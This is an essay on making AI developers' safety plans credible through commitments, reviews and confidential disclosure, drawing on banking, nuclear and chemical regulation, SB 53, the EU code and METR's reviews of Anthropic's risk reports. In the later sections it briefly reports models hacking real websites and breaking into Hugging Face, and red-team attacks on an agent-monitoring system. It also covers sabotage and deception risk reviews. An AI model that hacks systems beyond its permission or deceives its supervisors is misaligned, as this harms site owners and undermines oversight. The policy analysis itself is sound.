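A developer can prove that it has written a plan without revealing the plan yet. Scientists did this long before computers. In 1676, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an alphabetical list of letters, "ceiiinosssttuu", and two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, or "as the extension, so the force". A developer can now use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical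 way to find another document that produces the same one. The developer publishes the string today and the plan in, say, three years, and anyone can then check that they match.

A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan, which is a short string computed from the text. When it later released the plan, outsiders could easily recompute the fingerprint to check that the text hadn't changed. The developer should add some random text to the document first, so that nobody can check guesses about its contents against the fingerprint. It could also publish a separate fingerprint for each chapter, which would let it reveal its stopping conditions while keeping its security measures secret. To show that it wasn't choosing among several plans, it could number its fingerprints and promise to release the document behind each one by a fixed date. This method can't show that the company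 followed the plan.

Spending can persuade outsiders that a developer has a plan only if it would be a worse deal for a developer without one. Suppose that convincing outsiders is worth $10 million to a developer, and that building a $20 million secure facility for testing dangerous models would convince them. A developer whose plan requires the facility gets $15 million of use from it, so the signal costs only $5 million. A developer with no plan gets no use from the facility and would lose $10 million overall by building it, so it won't. But if a developer with no plan could get the same $15 million of use by developing products there, both kinds of developer would build it, and outsiders would learn nothing. Outsiders also need to see the money spent, because a developer without a plan can make the same promises. OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its computing power for its superintelligence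 team was only a promise of this kind when the company made it.

One false claim can undo the trust a company has built through several accurate ones. Suppose 90 per cent of a candid company's dated claims about itself come true, compared with 60 per cent of a careless company's. If an outsider starts with a probability of 0.30 that a company is candid, five accurate claims in a row raise it to about 0.76. Each accurate claim multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a false claim divides them by 4, cancelling more than three accurate ones. But a company with an excellent record on small matters may still break a promise that would cost it billions to keep, because it has never had to keep one that expensive.

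### Where the models could mislead

A developer may not know how good its own plan is, because nobody has had to control a superintelligence. Suppose its estimate of the plan's quality always falls between 0.25 and 0.75. If the disadvantage of publishing is worth 0.1 on the same scale, developers now stay silent whenever their estimate is below 0.45, and the silent developers' plans average 0.35. When developers knew the quality of their plans exactly, the plans of the silent ones averaged only 0.1. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) describes a similar finding by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, that companies disclose more readily when their information is more precise. Outsiders should therefore judge silence less harshly on open scientific questions. They can be stricter about facts a company certainly knows, such as how many people work on safety.

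Companies can also exploit this kind of uncertainty. Smith describes a model by Ronald Dye in which some firms have no information and can't prove it. Suppose publishing is free, but one developer in five doesn't know how good its plan is. The other four can hide any plan worth less than about 0.31, because outsiders can't tell them from the one that doesn't know. Z.ai gave uncertainty as its reason for not publishing, and a company that knew its plan was bad could give the same reason. The example assumes that the uninformed developers' plans are average. A company that has never written a plan is in a worse position than one with an average plan, so outsiders should be more suspicious of silence if many companies are likely to have no plan.

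Developers may also lose more by publishing better plans, since those contain more that rivals would want to copy. Suppose the loss is a fixed share of the plan's quality. Every developer publishes if the share is below half, but none does if it is above half, because even a developer with a perfect plan would keep less than the 0.5 it gets by staying silent. When none publishes, outsiders learn nothing from a developer's silence. Redacting the techniques and publishing everything else could bring the share back below half.

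Companies reveal more bad news than these models predict, according to research that Smith cites. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue them for hiding a problem. A model based only on short-term reputation would not predict announcements like Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors.

The examples so far assume that the reviewer is independent. Suppose instead that there is a 25 per cent chance that the reviewer will endorse anything, perhaps because it hopes for more work from the company. An endorsement then raises the probability that the plan is good to only 0.52, compared with 0.67 if the reviewer is certainly independent. Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and says that reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on work for AI developers. But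 Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval.

Even an honest reviewer may find a plan for superintelligence hard to judge. If a reviewer were only one and a half times as likely to endorse a good plan as a bad one, an endorsement would raise the probability that the plan is good from 0.34 to 0.43. A reviewer can help readers by separating what it checked, such as whether a monitoring system works today, from its opinion of whether the whole plan would succeed.

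A developer could also consult several honest reviewers and publish only a favourable verdict. A bad plan has a 20 per cent chance of being endorsed by a single reviewer, but a 49 per cent chance of being endorsed by at least one of three reviewers who make independent mistakes. An outsider who knows the developer might have done this should raise their probability that the plan is good only to about 0.51. The developer can avoid this suspicion by announcing each review before it starts and letting the reviewer publish the result, so that outsiders will notice a missing verdict.

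## Public and confidential versions in banking, nuclear and chemical safety

For decades, American banks, nuclear plants and chemical plants have shown officials more of their safety planning than they have shown the public. All three industries have had serious failures, so we can check whether secrecy hid the problem or officials knew about it and did too little.

| | Large banks | Nuclear plants | Chemical plants |
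|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A summary of the bank's plan for its own failure, regulators' letters about the plan, and stress test results | Most safety analyses, and inspectors' findings on safety | Accident records and prevention measures, plus worst-case scenarios in supervised reading rooms |
| What stays confidential | The full plan, examination reports and ratings | Details of guards, alarms and other defences against attack | Complete copies of the worst-case scenarios |
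| Who draws the line | Bank regulators | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under the Atomic Energy Act | Congress, through a 1999 law |
| Main penalties | Limits on growth, then forced sales of businesses | Civil and criminal penalties for mishandling protected information | Fines for companies that break the planning rules and for officials who release restricted scenarios |

### Plans for a bank's own failure

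Lehman Brothers had no workable plan for its own bankruptcy when it failed in September 2008, and panic spread around the world. In 2010, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system.

eCFR's *Resolution Plans* (2019) requires much of what an outsider would want from an end-to-end AI safety plan. A full plan must state its assumptions, the actions the bank would take, how long each would take, and what could stop them from working. It must also name the senior official responsible and give a timetable for fixing known weaknesses. Most of this goes into a confidential section. The public section summarizes such things as the bank's main businesses, its principal officers and, "at a high level", its strategy, but it doesn't have to list the bank's weaknesses.

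Regulators partly make up for this by publishing their own verdicts. In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced their findings on the plans of eight of the largest American banks. They jointly found that five of the plans were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). They disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and neither rejected Citigroup's plan. The Federal Reserve published letters listing what each bank had to fix, and the five banks whose plans both agencies rejected had until 1 October to do so.

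Four of the banks fixed their deficiencies. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) explains that Wells Fargo had fixed only one of its three, so the regulators barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies. If it failed again the following March, they would cap the size of its non-bank business, and after two years they could order it to sell parts of itself. Its next revision passed.

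People who couldn't read the confidential sections still learned that the regulators were willing to reject a plan, which makes an approval more credible. But the two agencies can impose a penalty only if both agree. If each independently caught a bad plan 80 per cent of the time, both would catch it only 64 per cent of the time. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each avoided a formal joint notice because only one agency rejected its plan.

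Ten years later, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans from the eight largest domestic banks and 56 foreign ones. The public sections of the plans contain too little for outsiders to tell whether the banks learned to write better plans or the regulators became easier to satisfy.

None of the eight American banks has gone bankrupt, so none of their plans has been used. The nearest test was Credit Suisse. Swiss regulators had spent years planning how to wind it up if it failed, but when it was close to collapse in March 2023, the government arranged a takeover by UBS instead of carrying out the regulators' plan.

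### Secret ratings and public stress tests

Bank examiners confidentially grade banks and warn them about problems. As Dailey explains in the magazine *Bank Director*, the secrecy covers examination reports, ratings, some enforcement actions and a bank's internal documents about them. A bank generally needs the FDIC's permission to show any of this to outsiders. The usual justification is that banks are franker with examiners who can't publish what they hear, and that news of a bad rating could cause a bank to fail by making depositors rush to withdraw their money.

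Yet the Federal Reserve also publishes the results of stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. It announced the first results in May 2009, during the financial crisis, and said that 10 of 19 banks needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Investors became calmer, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital that the banks couldn't raise themselves. Regulators can publish a weakness fairly safely if somebody is ready to fix it.

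Silicon Valley Bank avoided much of this public scrutiny. It grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, below the $250 billion at which a bank's parent company has to file a living will. Its first stress test was not due until 2024. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that day.

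Outsiders could have seen the danger in the bank's public accounts, which showed that by September 2022 it had unrealised losses of nearly $16 billion on bonds it meant to keep, about equal to its total capital. Most of its deposits were above the government's insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money.

Only officials and the bank knew what the examiners thought. The Federal Reserve (2023) later revealed that the bank had 31 unaddressed warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners identified problems with how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. From 2017 to 2021, they rated its management satisfactory and its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors on demand, strong. They were still preparing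 to lower its rating for interest rate risk when it failed.

Supervisors therefore had the information but acted too slowly. Confidentiality hid their inaction, though not the bank's losses. Publishing the warnings in 2022 might have started a run sooner, but a congressional committee that knew about them could have asked the supervisors why they were delaying.

Secrecy has also prolonged the argument over why supervisors waited. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after Congress changed the law in 2018. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that another governor, Michelle Bowman, objected that an outsider without the full supervisory record and extensive staff interviews would be at a disadvantage in investigating a failure. Bowman later succeeded Barr, and the Federal Reserve hired the consultancy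 Starling to do an independent review.

According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), Starling's first findings were that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 but were afraid to act unless they were certain they were right. Starling didn't think the looser rules had caused the delay. Senators had already alleged that Starling had a significant conflict of interest, in a letter to Bowman that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June. Starling's final report is due in early 2027, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). Barr's review came with more than two dozen confidential documents, which let outsiders check some of its claims, but for the rest they still depend on investigators the Federal Reserve chose.

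The Federal Reserve now sends its senior officials a monthly report of unresolved concerns. This may make its staff work faster, but outsiders still cannot see whether the senior officials act. The agency could also publish the number of open warnings at each bank after a delay of, say, two years. The delay would probably keep the figures from starting a bank run, and they could still embarrass a supervisor who had ignored the warnings.

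### What the nuclear regulator kept public

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides what to publish mainly by subject. It publishes most of what it knows about how a reactor could break down and withholds details of how someone could attack one. Safeguards Information, which covers subjects such as guard forces and alarm systems, is unclassified, but the companies that hold it must protect it closely. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, readers normally need a reason to know the information, an FBI criminal record check, and a background check showing that they are trustworthy. An older version from the NRC also lists people outside the industry who could qualify, including members of congressional committees, state governors, local police, and representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Anyone who breaks the handling rules can face civil and criminal penalties (Federal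 Register, 2005).

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its whole website offline. It restored the site in stages but left out documents that it thought could help an attacker. In 2004, it stopped publishing the results of security inspections and closed its online library for several weeks to remove more documents. It continued to publish most safety analyses and its inspectors' safety findings, which it colour-codes from green (least serious) to red (most serious).

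Secrecy meant to protect security can also hide safety problems. In 2004, the commission also began to withhold nearly all its documents about Nuclear Fuel Services, a company in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the navy. In March 2006, about 35 litres of a solution of highly enriched uranium leaked at the plant. If enough of it had collected in one place, it could have started a nuclear chain reaction and killed a worker. The commission knew about the leak and ordered the company to improve, but confidentiality hid the accident from people living near the plant until a report to Congress disclosed it more than a year later. By then, the normal deadline for requesting a hearing on the order had passed. After members of Congress complained, the commission released many of the documents.

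Publication doesn't guarantee that officials will act in time. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the cooling water. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had worried about cracks in the lid and had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until February 2002. The commission's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced this decision. The owner had also misled the commission about its inspections of the lid, in letters that would have misled outside readers too. In 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

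### Worst cases in a reading room

Under the Clean Air Act, companies that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must write risk management plans. Each plan lists recent accidents, describes how the company prevents them, and estimates how far a worst-case release could spread and how many people live within that distance.

The company can't choose convenient assumptions for its worst case. For a toxic gas, it has to assume that its largest container empties within ten minutes in a light wind of 1.5 metres a second, which disperses the gas slowly. Alyeska faced no such rule when it assumed good weather in planning for an oil spill in Prince William Sound.

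In the late 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended to put chemical companies' safety plans, including their worst-case accident scenarios, on the internet. The FBI warned that terrorists could use a searchable list of these scenarios to rank targets by the number of people they could kill. Even if each scenario revealed little, the full collection would have been what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. In 1999, Congress restricted access to the scenarios but required companies to summarise them for their neighbours at public meetings.

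People can still read the full scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* counts 55 of these rooms. According to an archived version of EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, readers may take notes but not make copies, and each month they may see the scenarios for up to ten facilities located anywhere in the country. About 12,000 facilities file plans, so at that rate one person would need about 100 years to read every facility's scenarios.

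That limit makes it very hard to compile a national list of targets, but it also makes it hard to compare thousands of scenarios, which would be a good way to find companies that have underestimated the danger. People can still enter their home address in the EPA's Vulnerable Zone Indicator System to learn whether it might be within reach of an accident, without seeing the scenario. An AI regulator could similarly answer some questions about a confidential plan without releasing any of its text.

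The rest of each plan was never meant to be secret, but online access to it has been intermittent. The EPA said in a fact sheet that it would put the plans online, apart from the restricted parts, by the end of 2000. It removed them after September 2001. The agency launched a new search tool in March 2024 and took it down in May 2025, according to the campaign group Coming Clean, although EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still lists such a tool. Anyone can request the unrestricted parts of the database under the Freedom of Information Act, and independent researchers have used EPA data to rebuild the tool. Taking it down therefore protected very little, but made the information harder to find for residents who didn't know about the alternatives.

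The rules did not prevent a disaster at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas. On 17 April 2013, a fire there set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders. The depot's owner had filed a risk management plan for ammonia and had reported no risk of fire or explosion. The plan did not cover ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list of chemicals that require one.

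The reading rooms didn't contribute to the failure, because the plan didn't mention the danger. The company should have reported its ammonium nitrate to the Department of Homeland Security but didn't. It had reported the chemical to state and local officials under another law, but nobody used that information to warn the firefighters or move the chemical away from the nearby school and nursing home. In 2014, the Texas attorney general decided that the state could keep such chemical inventories confidential because of the risk of terrorism, which made it harder for people in other towns to check for the same danger.

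### What a similar system for AI would need

Giving the public and officials different versions of a plan works only if the officials can recognise a bad plan. Bank examiners know what happens during a bank run, and engineers can calculate how a gas cloud spreads. Nobody has an established method for showing that a highly capable model isn't deceiving its supervisors, so an AI regulator could not yet write a standard worst case like the one for toxic gas. It could still require companies to make specific worst-case assumptions, such as that a model can tell when someone is testing it.

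Regulators can learn by reviewing weak plans. Bank regulators received the first living wills in 2012 but didn't jointly reject any from the largest American banks until 2016. An AI regulator might not have four years if AI automates research as soon as Anthropic thinks it could. The regulator would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, and even established agencies don't always keep theirs. Kitco (2026) reported that Bowman's overhaul of bank supervision aims to cut the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff in Washington by 30 per cent.

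Officials also need the power to reject a plan and to impose a penalty that the company will notice. Wells Fargo couldn't expand some of its businesses until it fixed its living will. The depot in West paid the EPA only $2,300 in 2006 over problems with its plan. California's law on safety frameworks doesn't require developers to convince any official that their frameworks are credible. A penalty like the one for banks could stop a developer from training a larger model until it corrected its plan, while leaving its existing products on the market.

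Someone who knows the full plan has to make sure that the public version doesn't mislead. The public section of a living will could be accurate and still leave out every serious weakness, which is why the regulators' published letters matter. For AI, a reviewer could list the weaknesses and remove only the details that would help an attacker. This would be safest for weaknesses that the company had begun to fix. A company that had no solution might fear that customers and staff would all leave at once, as depositors do in a bank run. But the public has a stronger claim to know about these weaknesses than about a bank's, because nobody can opt out of the risk of an AI catastrophe as they can withdraw a deposit.

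A company will also want to know what happens if its plan leaks. The rules on Safeguards Information are a useful model because they protect unclassified documents in private hands, require checks on each reader and penalize disclosure. But they depend on Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, and similar rules for AI companies would need a similar law. Penalties also don't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a plan. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had been reading officials' emails, including sensitive information about banks' finances. Since July 2026, the FDIC and the other federal bank regulators have promised to tell banks about such breaches within 72 hours of discovering them.

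Regulators can also decide that they have kept too much secret. In August 2026, the OCC proposed letting banks share examination material with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time, and the FDIC had proposed something similar in June, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). The OCC would also delete the references to criminal penalties from its rule, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. These changes would mainly help banks do business, and would not have made Silicon Valley Bank's 31 warnings public.

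The failures in California and Texas also show that it matters which companies and dangers the rules cover. Silicon Valley Bank was $39 billion below the size at which it would have needed a living will, and the chemical that exploded in West wasn't on the list. This problem is especially likely with AI, because its dangers change faster than officials can rewrite a list. Even Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks when the company needed one. A regulator would need the power to ask about dangers its rules don't yet mention.

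Finally, companies and regulators in the existing systems can usually identify the people at risk. A chemical company maps the area an accident could affect, and officials there can plan for one. Foreign banks with large American operations have to file living wills in the United States, so American officials can protect American interests. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone, including people whose governments have no power over the developer and no right to read its plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency's access to Safeguards Information is a small precedent for letting an international body read such documents, but it depends on an agreement that the United States chose to sign.

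## Confidential disclosure of AI safety plans to governments and reviewers

American bank regulators can read a bank's plan for its own failure and reject it. No official has that power over an AI developer's plan for superintelligence. The disclosure laws passed so far don't require developers to write such a plan, but they do require them to show officials a few things that the public can't see. Anthropic has volunteered to show outside reviewers more.

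### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies most fully to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

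The company may make any cuts needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself. It must also keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to anyone.

California receives much narrower information in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It also reports serious incidents. Nobody can obtain these documents through a public records request.

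The EU relies far more on confidential disclosure. A company that signs the EU's code of practice sends the AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each new model. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is the closest thing to a developer's stopping conditions that any government is entitled to receive.

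| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office, and a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Assessment of a new model | Public summary | Full report to the AI Office, and a public summary on the same condition |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
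| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Californian penalty is less than 0.001 per cent of the cash that Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic holds. California's officials know little more about a company's framework than the public does. European officials know much more, but the public can't tell whether they act on it, just as Americans couldn't tell whether regulators were acting on what they knew about Silicon Valley Bank.

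California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol on request, redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53.

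### California's next steps

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. In November, Ziosi and colleagues defended the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They also thought California needed to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

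Eight days later, Governor Newsom's office published recommendations that go much further. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and release. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), also promises more transparency about automated AI research, the part of a long-term plan that outsiders know least about.

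These recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom had recently signed two bills that could supply some of the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

### How Anthropic's voluntary scheme works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the most detailed voluntary procedure for showing outsiders what the public can't see. It covers risk reports, and works roughly like this:

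1. Staff write a full report. At least 200 employees receive it without any redactions, and everyone else with regular clearance receives a version with very few.
2. The company cuts material from the public version. It gives four grounds: legal duties such as export controls and contracts, intellectual property, public safety, and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, so it can add others.
3. It discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason, which will often be very general.
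4. An outside reviewer, whom Anthropic selects and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves, receives the report within a week of the board. Anthropic can hide a passage from the reviewer only if the law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would cost the company a legal right.
5. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish an opinion within 30 days. The reviewer can't reveal confidential information but is otherwise free to criticise the report and the company.

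The reviewer has to address the redactions as well as the argument. In the opinion, the reviewer covers how much Anthropic cut, whether its public reasons are convincing, whether it fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage is relevant to a point where the reviewer disagrees with the company. The last question is especially useful because readers can learn from the answer whether they are missing something that might change their minds.

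The review is mandatory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions leave readers of the public version unable to judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions meet this second condition. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review at any time.

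Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, omits one appendix entirely and lists it in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot tell what it is about. Anthropic also redacted an incident in the August report, and The Next Web counted that incident among the things outsiders would need to know about to settle their doubts. Claude had read the redacted account, but as Anthropic's own model it cannot take the place of an independent reader.

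### What METR has concluded

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk documents since October 2025. The first covered a pilot report on whether models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic (2025) had cut two kinds of passages from the published version: those that would help people misuse its models, and commercially sensitive ones with too little public value to justify publishing them. METR (2025) read the full text, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance.

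In March 2026, METR read a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages left out of the public version (METR, 2026). METR recounted in a later review that it had also seen a draft of an internal review and that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In the third and harshest review, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this. The argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR agreed with the conclusion because of what had emerged since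 the report, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

Much of this criticism didn't depend on secret material. Anyone could have noticed that the argument ignored partial automation, but few outsiders could have discovered the miscounted answer. The review also shows that METR is willing to tell a company its reasoning isn't good enough, even when that company has given it access.

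### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Reviewers of the August risk report had a more important disagreement to settle. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version that METR read. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

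The number matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is defined partly as a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, a year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold (9²) improvement. At 1.97 times the rate, the improvement is about 76-fold (9^1.97). The difference would hardly matter to someone worried about losing control of AI, but only the 81-fold improvement reaches the threshold.

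In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public had been told firmly that this had not yet happened, and the reviewers, who had read the full version, could tell them that it might have. Supporters of confidential review hope it will work this way.

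On the same day, METR published a longer investigation, for which it had interviewed staff and seen internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks, based on her reading of the investigation and the policy, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

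Anthropic could dispute this without disputing METR's figure. Its threshold concerns the whole range of AI capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The threshold also requires the company to expect the trend to lead to even greater acceleration. But the public can assess only part of such an argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

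That is a better reason than most for withholding evidence, because details of how a company doubled its pace would help its competitors a lot, and if they all sped up, everyone would have less time to prepare. METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another qualified reader might interpret that evidence differently, and so far the public has only METR's interpretation. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the investigation at all.

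### A committee asks to see the evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, repeating that the material could accelerate other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

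Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne identifies the gap in Anthropic's argument in his reply. A committee of MPs doesn't build AI, so the information would accelerate competitors only if it leaked. Anthropic may think politicians and their staff would protect it less well than METR does, but White doesn't argue this in the letter. Even if they would, the company could let members read the report in a secure room, much as Americans read chemical companies' worst-case scenarios. Or it could ask technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, with which it already works, to read the report and brief the committee.

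In the United States, the Office of Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the incidents in which its models hacked real websites, including whether it had disclosed them to any government body. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full METR report. A voluntary scheme lets the company choose which readers to trust, and so far Anthropic has shared more with METR than it has been willing to give a parliament.

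### What the other developers show

Anthropic has opened its risk reports to outside review more than its rivals have, but its rivals also disclose some things in confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government's AI institute test major models before release, and Google has let the institute's British counterpart test Gemini. Officials learn much more from these tests about what a model can do than about what the company intends to do next.

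Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for a pilot study of risks inside AI companies. Each company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, and could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. It called the pilot an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies had to approve some of its reports, but said it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

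xAI wasn't among the four. But it did sign the safety chapter of the EU's code in 2025, as part of which it must send the AI Office its full framework. Meta refused to sign the code and yet took part in METR's pilot. A company that is open with one kind of reader may therefore be closed to another, and nobody outside has seen comparable documents from all five.

METR has also tested defences directly. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October, staff from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A company can learn more about one step of its plan from an exercise like this than a reviewer could by reading the plan.

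A company's edits to a tester's report may be harmless. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers could take some comfort from having the list, which they would not have had if the redactions had been silent.

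### Too few reviewers, and too close

METR wrote all five of the published reviews of Anthropic's risk documents described here, so any weakness in its judgment is a weakness in the whole scheme. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected AI to speed up research so much, although the companies had been saying so.

Anthropic doesn't want reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI developers. METR (2026) worked unpaid when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still needs the companies' permission to see anything. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos evaluation, and it could veto publication of a review of the misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in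 high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators.

METR's criticisms in May and November are good evidence that it hasn't become lenient, but they can't show what happens when a reviewer and a company disagree about something that could stop a product launch. A reviewer with a legal right of access, like a bank examiner, would be less at risk of losing access over such a disagreement.

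Officials can have conflicts of interest too. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, much of it on AI, and had advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he accepted a senior role at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026) called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

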